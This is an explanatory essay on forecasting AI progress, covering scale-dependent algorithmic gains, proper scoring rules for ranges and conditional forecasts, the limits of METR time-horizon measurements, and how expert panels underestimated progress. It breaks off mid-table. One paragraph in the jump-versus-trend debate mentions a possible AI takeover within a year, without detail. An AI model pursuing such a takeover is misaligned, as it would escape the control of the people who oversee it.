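Researchers usually measure the size of an advance by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Ho, Besiroglu and others estimated in 2024 that all the advances in language models from 2012 to 2023 had together cut that compute 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which advances were responsible.

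They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Starting from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they swapped in older components one at a time and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87 when done before each block instead of after. A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of representing word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. The compute needed differed by less than 5% between the learning-rate schedules they compared.

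The gains also overlapped. The comparison started from the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to transformers, predicted that a modern transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run even worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so replacing one part at a time exaggerates what each part contributes.

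Even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this scale. They therefore trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million and 29 million parameters respectively. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a better loss of 4.4.

The advantage grew because the two scaling laws have different exponents. The reducible loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs and $C^{-0.093}$ for transformers. If $C$ is the compute given to the transformer, then

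$$\text{gain} \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx C^{\,0.39}$$

so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. Restoring the older optimiser, or four older components together, hardly changed the transformer's exponent, so those gains stayed about the same size at every scale tested.

Gundlach and colleagues count one other advance as scale-dependent, the move from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. They calculated its value from Hoffmann's formula and extended all their results to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the amount of compute they give for a notable 2023 model.

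| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| **Total** | **3,360-fold** | **100%** |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The total reconstructed gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000.

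This reconstruction extrapolates far beyond its data. By the usual approximation, the largest LSTM took about $10^{17}$ operations to train, so the 2023 figure extrapolates to some 130,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an earlier version of the calculation as "heroically extrapolating". Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total with the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. With the curves anchored to the results at $10^{16}$ operations, the total ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. With less favourable anchoring, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the finding that a few changes dominated is more reliable than any of the totals. But that finding also depends on how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs, and they acknowledge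 that better settings could narrow the gap.

Their list of small advances may not be final either. They counted mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later papers, one estimating a 7-fold gain at $10^{22}$ operations and the other a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$. The papers disagree on the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute.

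Better data could account for much of what is missing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with up to $10^{19}$ operations. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. These gains overlapped. Multiplied together they come to 44-fold, but the yearly rate that Patel and Han measured for both at once implies only about 15-fold. They warn that their models were too small to show some gains from better designs, and that careful filtering of data may matter less for large models.

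This history suggests many small gains and a few very large ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying similarly that companies often find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. It takes about 13 gains of 1.2-fold to equal one 10-fold gain, and more if their effects overlap.

### Why a large advance can look small

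As an invented example, suppose a new design needs twice as much compute as the standard one in a small test, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. An alternative tweak gives a 1.5-fold efficiency gain at every scale.

| Training compute (operations) | Gain from the new design | Gain from the tweak |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 0.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| $10^{20}$ | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
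| $10^{22}$ | 8-fold | 1.5-fold |
| $10^{24}$ | 32-fold | 1.5-fold |

A university team with only enough compute for the test in the first row would probably drop the new design and publish the tweak. A second test at $10^{17}$ operations would help because the new design would do even worse there, and the team might notice the trend. But Lourie and colleagues found that small models need an especially long search for good settings, and a team that searches too little could get the slope wrong.

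Something like this has happened before. Josephson describes multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models that already had enough memory, so its benefits weren't obvious. It became important as models grew. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes similarly explains why it took two years to correct Kaplan's rule. The mistake cost little until training runs became huge, and finding it meant paying for many large runs.

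Researchers can reduce this problem by extrapolating from small experiments, an objection Josephson attributes to Tom Davidson. Josephson replies that a leading laboratory's "small" experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. The problem is therefore worse for outsiders than for the companies whose models set records.

Delayed recognition complicates the Lindy estimate, which starts from the date of the last advance. People recognised the transformer's full importance only after others had scaled it up. An equally important design may already have appeared in a 2025 paper with unimpressive results on a small model. Forethought adds that growing compute makes such designs easier to spot, because even a badly built version eventually beats a well-tuned rival. A design found late may also look more dramatic, since it would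 start with a larger advantage.

### A jump or a steeper line?

In a debate with several critics under the bear case, Ruthenis maintained that big inventions don't come from adjusting the best existing technology. Ruthenis argued that nobody got to the aeroplane by improving carriages, and that going from simple fully connected networks to transformers was a similar leap.

The critics replied that this leap had many intermediate steps. LSTMs came in between, researchers were using attention for translation three years before the transformer, and the transformer paper combined several ideas. The critics also pointed to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 21 innovations cut the training time 15-fold, an average reduction of about 12% each. One critic looked at a graph of language models' prediction error over time and saw no jump when transformers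 arrived. The slope may have changed, but by less than a factor of two.

Ruthenis then suggested how both sides could be right. A new approach usually looks promising in theory but works very badly at first. People tinker with it, and it becomes commercially viable as soon as it is slightly better than the old one. The design changes completely, but the best available performance rises smoothly. Early cars, for example, were only a little better than horses.

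Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest another reason for a smooth graph. They estimate the transformer's efficiency advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute. But with the LSTM's exponent of 0.067, using 77 times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by only a quarter. If the field took two or three years to realise that gain, a graph of loss could easily look continuous, while a graph of efficiency would show a much larger break.

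The steeper slope would keep adding to progress afterwards. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, and this ninefold growth in effective compute produces the ECI's recent gain of 14 points a year. If a new design's advantage grew with training compute as the transformer's did over LSTMs, it would multiply effective compute by an extra $3^{0.39}$, or about 1.5, each year. The ECI would then rise by about 17 points a year, a noticeable but not explosive increase in pace.

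One critic expected a little faster change, with an innovation in 2027 that overtakes transformers in 2029 and then makes progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast. The same critic estimated that a design leading to an AI takeover within a year, which Ruthenis thinks possible, would need roughly an eightfold change. Nothing in the history of language models comes close to that. The 2024 break in benchmark trends is the best recent evidence for abrupt change, but reasoning models extended language models instead of replacing them.

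Byrnes expects a replacement to be far more sudden. Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have improved efficiency only about tenfold, apart from the gains from the transformer and the correction to Kaplan's rule, so researchers got most of the available efficiency soon after finding the right approach. The argument also assumes that a brain-like successor would need little compute and no huge collection of text, which would make experiments quick. The ablations give the first claim some support, but the second describes a system nobody has built. If it is wrong, the new design may need years of scaling and tuning, as the last one did.

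### How measurement changes the apparent pace

A scale-dependent advance can also make it look as if researchers keep finding new advances. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger models that all use the same mixture-of-experts transformer. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM of equal performance grows by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at twofold. The algorithm is the same throughout, so the growth in the first comparison comes entirely from using more compute.

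Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that algorithmic efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023 for developers who kept scaling up compute. For a developer who stayed at $10^{16}$ operations, the total gain may have been only 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. If compute growth slowed, some of the measured algorithmic progress would slow with it, which matters for forecasts in which compute slows but algorithms "keep their pace".

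Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks how much this inflates AI companies' estimates. The answer depends on which models the companies compare. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. It can then measure the new methods in two ways.

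1. **At the new scale.** The 2025 methods would have needed $10^{26}$ operations to match the 2026 model. Dividing by the $3 \times 10^{25}$ it used gives a gain of about 3.3-fold.
2. **At the old scale.** The company trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only $10^{25}$ operations. The 2025 methods would have needed $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ to match it, so the gain is 2.5-fold.

The second figure applies to a future in which AI speeds up research while compute stays fixed. Davidson thinks the difference is small because companies probably compare models only months apart, before compute has grown much. A comparison going back to LSTMs would include years of growth in compute.

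That is a fair objection to applying the whole LSTM result to a company's yearly figures. But it depends on a guess about how companies measure progress, and even Davidson's invented numbers cut the yearly growth rate, on a log scale, by about a quarter. A cut of that size could determine whether AI progress becomes self-sustaining. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, found a self-sustaining acceleration with fixed compute in 49% of its simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. Davidson asks companies to publish the second measurement, which would be more useful than another outside estimate.

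Outside estimates differ enormously, partly because they measure different things, so one rate can't safely be substituted for another. Patel and Han's figures imply 1.24-fold progress a year from model designs alone. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI post, gives a personal best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and includes better data and training after the pretraining stage. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gets its much higher figure by measuring how little compute later models need to match an existing ability. A developer catching up can copy or learn from more advanced models, which a developer at the frontier doesn't have.

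### What a forecaster should write down

A forecaster can account for breakthroughs explicitly by stating the probability that an advance arrives, a distribution for its size and the delay before it affects the best models. In a forecast of the ECI at the end of 2029, for example, continuing at 14 points a year from Fable 5.2's score would give about 218.

The forecaster counts only advances as important as the transformer. Lindy's law gives a 25% chance that one will be published within three years.

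**Delay.** Suppose a new design takes two years to go from publication to setting records. An advance published after 2027 would then come too late, which seems to cut the probability to 10%. But the same delay means that a design published in 2025 or 2026 might not have shown its value yet. The forecaster can rule out a new advance only for the seven years up to 2024, so the chance that one affects the record by the end of 2029 is

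$$1 - \frac{7}{7+3} = 30\%$$

Ignoring designs that already exist would therefore understate the chance by a factor of three.

**Size.** The forecaster gives a 50% chance that the advance multiplies effective compute by 3 at the scale of the largest training runs, a 35% chance that it multiplies it by 10 and a 15% chance that it multiplies it by 100. If ninefold growth in effective compute adds 14 points, these gains add about 7, 15 and 29 points, with a probability-weighted average of 13.

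The possible advance raises the average forecast by only $0.3 \times 13$, or about 4 points, to 222. It has a much larger effect on the top of the range, adding a 4.5% chance of a score near 247. These figures are based on the full gain arriving by the end of 2029. If it builds up gradually, the score at that date will be lower, though progress after that will be faster.

All of these inputs are guesses, but other people can dispute each one separately. The forecaster should add only advances that are larger than usual, because the existing trend already includes the ordinary ones. The forecaster should also state the level of compute used to estimate an advance's size. If training runs stop growing in 2028, a design whose advantage grows with scale will help less than the forecaster assumed, and researchers may take longer to notice it.

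## How to score ranges and conditional forecasts

If a forecaster gives a 4.5% chance of an ECI near 247 at the end of 2029, no single result can show that the forecast was right or wrong. To compare such forecasts, people use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

### Rewarding honest forecasts

A scoring rule should give forecasters no incentive to misreport their beliefs. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that proper rules meet this requirement. A rule is proper if an honest report gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well.

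Some rules that look reasonable fail this test. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the example of the absolute score, which depends on the gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has a 70% chance. The average gap is $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ if they report 70% but only 0.30 if they report 100%, so they do better by exaggerating. Squaring the gap gives the Brier score, which removes this incentive because the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

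Ranges need a different rule. If judges only counted how often the outcome fell inside the range, everyone would predict that a benchmark score will lie between 0 and 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) describe an interval score that also charges for width. For a central interval from $L$ to $U$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-a$,

$$\text{score} = (U - L) + \frac{2}{a}\,d$$

where $d$ is the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval, or zero if it falls inside. For an 80% interval, $a$ is 0.2, so each point outside costs 10. Suppose four people give 80% intervals for a benchmark on which the best model ends up scoring 94%.

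| Interval | Width | Distance outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 45 | 25 | 49 | 515 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 to 95 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| 85 to 96 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The narrow range does best if it is right and worst if it is badly wrong.

The factor $2/a$ makes the rule proper. Raising the upper limit by one point always adds a penalty of 1 for extra width, but it removes a penalty of 10 whenever the outcome lies above the limit. Raising it is therefore worthwhile as long as the forecaster thinks the chance of an outcome above the limit is more than 10%. The best upper limit leaves exactly 10% of the probability above the range, and by the same argument the best lower limit leaves 10% below it.

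### Scoring a whole distribution

An interval leaves out how the forecaster spreads the probability inside and outside it. Two common rules score the full distribution.

The logarithmic score is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability (or, for a continuous quantity, the probability density) that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gave an event a 25% chance receives a penalty of 1.4 if it happens, someone who gave it 4% receives 3.2, and someone who ruled it out receives an infinite penalty. Organisers sometimes cap the penalty for this reason. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) describes how the FluSight Challenge, a flu-forecasting contest, capped it at 10, and notes that the capped score is no longer proper. Once the penalty reaches the cap, a forecaster can move the remaining probability from a remote outcome to a likelier one without risking a larger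 penalty.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is more forgiving. In the notation of *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), slightly simplified,

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx$$

Here $F(x)$ is the stated probability that the outcome will be at most $x$, and the second term is 1 if the actual outcome $y$ is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), a paper on financial risk, points out that the formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, as if the forecaster had answered "Will the score be at most 50%?", "At most 51%?" and so on.

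In the benchmark example, a forecast that spreads probability evenly between 20 and 95 gets a CRPS of 24, and one that spreads it evenly between 20 and 45 gets 57. The second forecast's logarithmic score would be infinite. The CRPS can also compare ranges with point forecasts, for which it equals the distance between the forecast and the outcome. A point forecast of 57.5, the midpoint of the wider range, scores 36.5, which is worse than the whole range's 24. The point forecast would have scored better than the range if the benchmark had ended near 57.5.

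For forecasts of AI progress, the choice between the two rules depends on how heavily forecasters should be penalized for overlooking a possibility. The logarithmic score more heavily penalizes a forecaster who gave almost no chance to a breakthrough that then happened. With only a few results, however, one such penalty can decide the comparison.

### Scores near 0 and 100%

Missing a benchmark score by two percentage points is a larger relative error in the share of wrong answers when the score is near 100%. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% interval of 40 to 47% and the result is 49%, while another gives 90 to 97% and the result is 99%. Both intervals are seven points wide and miss by two, so both score 27. But the lowest error rate in the second forecaster's interval was 3%, three times the actual 1%, while the lowest in the first forecaster's was 53%, close to the actual 51%.

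Log-odds make the difference visible. They replace a benchmark score $q$ with

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

which stretches the scale near both ends. Applying the interval score to the transformed numbers gives a penalty of 1.1 for the first forecast and 12.5 for the second. This transformation suits AI benchmarks because, under the ECI formula, log-odds rise in a straight line with a model's capability. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, the first forecaster's miss corresponds to 0.4 ECI points and the second's to 5.3. At 14 points a year, that is about ten days of progress compared with four and a half months.

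As with the ECI, scores of exactly 0 or 100% need a special rule, which the question has to state in advance. On some tests, the highest achievable score is also below 100%. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that broken or unfair tasks could keep scores at 98% however good the models become.

Time horizons need a logarithmic scale instead. Measured in hours, a forecast that misses an outcome of 1,000 hours by 10% is off by 100, while a forecast of six minutes for an outcome of one hour is off by only 0.9, even though it is wrong by a factor of ten. The interval score remains proper on either transformed scale. But the scale can affect who wins, so judges need to choose it before they know the results.

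### Calibration when one surprise affects everything

A calibration test compares stated probabilities with how often the events happened. About 80% of a forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the outcome. On 20 independent questions, a well-calibrated forecaster would average 16 hits and get 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time, so 12 hits would be fairly good evidence of overconfidence.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. A forecaster asked for 80% ranges could answer 0 to 100% on four questions out of five and give an absurd range on the fifth. The ranges would contain the right answer 80% of the time, as they should, but none would be useful. A proper score prevents this trick because it depends on both calibration and sharpness, meaning how narrow the forecasts are.

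The bigger problem for AI is that one surprise, such as the reasoning models of 2024, can affect many questions at once. Suppose 20 intervals all depend on whether such a surprise occurs, and it has a 20% chance of occurring. A perfectly calibrated forecaster will then get all 20 right or all 20 wrong, and neither result shows much about the forecaster.

Usually the dependence is only partial. If the hits on $n$ questions have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they carry about as much information as

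$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 questions are worth about 4, and 200 are worth about 5. Adding more benchmarks from the same year therefore helps very little. It is better to repeat the forecast over many separate periods, but a yearly forecast made since 2023 has had only a few chances to fail. Hindcasts give more results, though successive ones often overlap, as in Epoch AI's tests on growing amounts of data.

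Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. This shortage also makes average scores unreliable. *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (2021) warns that the mean score from a small set of forecasts is usually very uncertain. Comparing two people on the same questions removes some of the luck, because a surprise affects both. It removes much less if one person expected fast progress on every question and the other slow progress, since a single surprise can then determine who scores better.

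### When the condition never occurs

If training compute keeps growing in 2027, nobody can check a forecast of what would have happened had it stopped, so judges would normally void it. Forecasters still do best by reporting the probability they believe, because it affects their score only if the condition is met.

Forecasters have much less incentive to think carefully about a conditional forecast when the condition is unlikely. Suppose a forecaster believes 70% but writes 50% to save effort. If the condition occurs, this worsens their Brier score by 0.04 on average. If the condition has only a 5% chance of occurring, the expected penalty is 0.002.

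One remedy is to ask about many conditions that will soon occur or fail to occur. If 20 independent conditions each have a 10% chance, judges can expect to score two forecasts, and there is a 12% chance that they can't score any. If each has a 50% chance, they can expect to score ten. If forecasters predict both what happens if a condition occurs and what happens if it doesn't, judges can always score one of the two forecasts. These questions test whether someone understands how compute, algorithms and ability are connected, but mostly for small changes. A forecaster who correctly predicts the effect of a slightly smaller chip order might still be wrong about the effect of a complete halt.

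A second remedy is to score the probability of the condition as well. The logarithmic score makes this easy because

$$-\ln P(C \text{ and } M) = -\ln P(C) - \ln P(M \mid C)$$

where $C$ is the condition and $M$ the milestone. Suppose compute doesn't slow and AI reaches the milestone.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that compute doesn't slow | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of the milestone in that case | 60% | 90% |
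| Penalty for the condition | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Penalty for the milestone | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| **Total** | **0.73** | **1.02** |

B predicted the effects of continued growth more accurately than A, but scored worse overall because B thought a slowdown was likely. Publishing the two penalties separately shows where each forecaster went wrong. Neither penalty measures the accuracy of what A and B predicted would happen in a slowdown.

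Judges can also check whether the probabilities are consistent, even if the condition never occurs. If someone's conditional forecasts imply an overall chance of 50% but they state 65%, there is a mistake somewhere. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* treats such contradictions as a sign that thinking about the condition changed the expert's mind. That makes sense during an interview, but the expert should settle on one set of numbers before anyone scores them. The essay also rules out conditions whose criteria overlap with those of the outcome. For example, "If the horizon passes 900 hours in November 2028" would be a poor condition for a question about whether it passes 1,000 hours in December.

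### Rerunning a forecast with the actual inputs

The third remedy comes from climate science. A projection of global warming depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit and how the climate responds. A modeller can get emissions wrong and the climate's response right, and it would be a mistake to reject the climate model because of a bad emissions forecast.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed. The researchers then compared the predicted warming per unit of forcing, which is the heating effect of greenhouse gases and other influences, and found that 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. They could do this without rerunning the old models, by dividing the predicted warming by the assumed forcing.

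An AI forecaster can do something similar by putting actual compute, spending and staff numbers into an old model. Suppose that in one model, each ninefold increase in effective compute adds 14 ECI points. Its author expects compute to quadruple and algorithmic efficiency to triple each year, and so predicts a gain of 32 points in two years. The actual gain is 30 points, but compute only doubled each year. With that growth rate, the model predicts a gain of only 23 points. The original forecast was close because the author overestimated compute growth and underestimated how much it would raise the score, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

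Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide without looking at the temperature, but AI researchers usually estimate algorithmic efficiency from how well models perform. If a rerun of the AI forecasting model predicted the ECI using "actual" algorithmic progress inferred from the rise in the ECI, it would succeed automatically. A fair rerun should use actual values only for inputs measured separately, such as chips, electricity and staff, and keep the original assumptions about everything else.

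It should also leave the rest of the model unchanged. According to METR, one setting in an AI Futures Project model, which controls how quickly doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the predicted date of the first fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Anyone free to adjust that setting afterwards could make the model fit almost any result. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's assessment of Anthropic. This produced a sensible update, but the match was not evidence for their model because they had selected for it.

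### Judging a set of scenarios

Scenarios without probabilities can't receive any of these scores, but we can still judge them as a set. The simplest test is whether the set covered what happened, and it should apply to combinations of quantities as well as single ones. For example, if every scenario has AI good at both programming and judgement or bad at both, the set fails when AI turns out to be good at programming but bad at judgement, even though each result alone is within the range.

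A set can pass this test just by being very broad, so it also matters whether its signposts helped distinguish between the scenarios. Signposts are events chosen in advance as evidence for one scenario over another. A good signpost is much more likely in some scenarios than in others.

Take the earlier forecaster who gave a 20% chance that progress slows, 50% that it continues and 30% that it accelerates. Suppose the signpost is a time horizon above 80 hours by mid-2027.

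| Path | Probability before | Chance of the signpost on this path | Probability after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| Progress continues | 50% | 60% | 51% |
| Progress accelerates | 30% | 90% | 46% |

Seeing the signpost almost rules out a slowdown but leaves continuation and acceleration about equally likely. Planners who need to distinguish those two need another signpost, such as how much AI speeds up research. Scenario writers can supply the chances in the third column even if they refuse to say how likely the scenarios are, and publishing those chances would let others check whether the signposts were informative. It would also help to ask several people afterwards which scenario had happened. If they disagreed, the descriptions were probably too vague.

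### When the measure runs out

All these methods assume that the outcome can be determined, which has become difficult for the strongest models. The title of METR's 20 November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes the abilities most relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Suppose two people had forecast this model's horizon with 80% intervals, one from 20 to 40 hours and the other from 8 to 64. Measured in doublings, the first interval has a width of 1 and the second a width of 3.

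| True horizon | Score for 20 to 40 hours | Score for 8 to 64 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 13.3 | 3 |
| 16 hours | 4.2 | 3 |
| 30 hours | 1 | 3 |
| 55 hours | 5.6 | 3 |

The narrower forecast wins if the true horizon was between about 17 and 46 hours and loses otherwise. METR's result is compatible with both.

The measurement can be less certain than the forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. If both distributions are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the typical error is a factor of 1.8 for the forecast and 1.9 for the measurement. Cotra explains that METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people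 would need for them, and that models now succeed on most of the test.

Harder tasks would help, but the supply hasn't kept up with the models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly because of extra evidence from Anthropic.

The November update also covered work that a computer can't mark. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. These tests are closer to real research, but people have to mark them and may disagree. A forecast about "AI's research ability" could look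 right if scored on the programming tasks but wrong if scored on these.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a similar gap between tests and everyday work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons that people infer from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. With a four-month doubling time, a factor of 33 equals about 20 months of progress, so a question about "the 80% time horizon" could have two answers that far apart. The gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly, because the two figures describe different kinds of task.

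### Writing a question that survives

Some precautions make it more likely that a question will still have a clear answer when it comes due.

1. Name the version of the measure. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. A forecast could have gone from right to wrong without any change in the models.
2. Fix the calculation too. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise time horizons by 28 to 47%.
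3. Ask about a ratio or a rate of growth where possible. METR's error margins are somewhat smaller for comparisons between models, since a task suite that flatters one model probably flatters the others.
4. If the question needs a level, choose a threshold that the test can measure. The early Mythos Preview result settles whether the model's horizon was above 8 hours fairly well, but not whether it was above 30.
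5. Say what happens if there is no result. METR doesn't test every model and warns against treating its figures as a complete record of the most capable ones. In one version of its list, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had no time horizon.
6. Add a second question that uses a different kind of evidence, such as the share of real research tasks that AI completes without help.

A question about the end of 2028 might then read:

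> By 31 March 2029, will METR publish a 50% time horizon for a model released in 2028 that is at least 16 times its longest for any model released in 2026? Both estimates must use the same task suite and method. The question is void if METR doesn't publish comparable estimates for both years, or if it describes either one only as a lower limit.

The last condition may void the question when the answer should be yes, because METR is most likely to report only a lower limit when models have improved very quickly. A better rule would count a lower limit for the 2028 model as a yes if that limit is at least 16 times a firm estimate for the 2026 model. Forecasters should also give the probability that the question will become void, because a high probability would mean that the field needs a better test before it can check the forecast.

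## How forecasts of AI progress have fared since 2024

Most of the forecasts from the past two years that have now come due were too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and so had a reason to favor this conclusion, but many of the forecasts come from published surveys that anyone can check.

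### The expert panel

The most detailed of these surveys is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Participants answer five or six questions roughly once a month, with prizes for accuracy. On most numerical questions they give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, so the range between the outer two should contain the result half the time.

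For one of the first questions, panelists predicted the highest score any model would reach on FrontierMath by each of three dates. FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of unpublished problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best model had solved 19% of them by April 2025.

| Deadline | Median expert | Typical expert's range | Median member of the public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
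| End of 2025 | 31% | 23–41% | 27% | 41% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 38–70% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 52–93% | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |

The 2025 result was just inside the typical range. The score for September 2026 is already above the ranges for 2027 and 2030, and it can only go up. These ranges should miss half the time, so two misses out of three are weak evidence against the forecasts, especially since the same rise in scores caused both. The size of the 2027 miss counts more against them, because the score was already 24 points above the top of the range with 15 months to go.

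The experts could have seen that their ranges were narrow by comparing their answers. Across all questions that asked for ranges, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variance to individual experts' uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. A typical expert's standard deviation was therefore $\sqrt{0.49}$, or 70%, of the whole panel's.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and reports forecasting 32% for the end of 2026, which would be a miss of 62 points. The date is a little puzzling because the panel's question covered 2025, 2027 and 2030. Todd also calls the forecast more bullish than most, but 32% for 2026 would have been below the median expert's path. If the figure was for 2025, the miss was about 9 points.

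Models' scores had risen from 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. A forecaster could instead have extended that trend, either in percentage points or in log-odds, the scale on which the ECI formula predicts a straight line.

| Method | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 31% | about 40%, reading between the dates |
| Straight line in percentage points | 34% | 50% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 77% | 98% |
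| **Result** | **41%** | **94%** |

The line in percentage points was slightly more accurate than the median expert both times. The log-odds line was much less accurate than either for 2025, but it was the only one of the three that came close for September 2026. Its slope depends heavily on the starting score of 1%, which represents only a handful of solved problems. Todd says one reason people forecast progress that is too slow is that they neglect the log-odds scale, on which going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

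### Forecasts one year ahead

Another group predicted FrontierMath results well. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, to forecast AI progress by the end of that year. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they expected much faster progress than most experts did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

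| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
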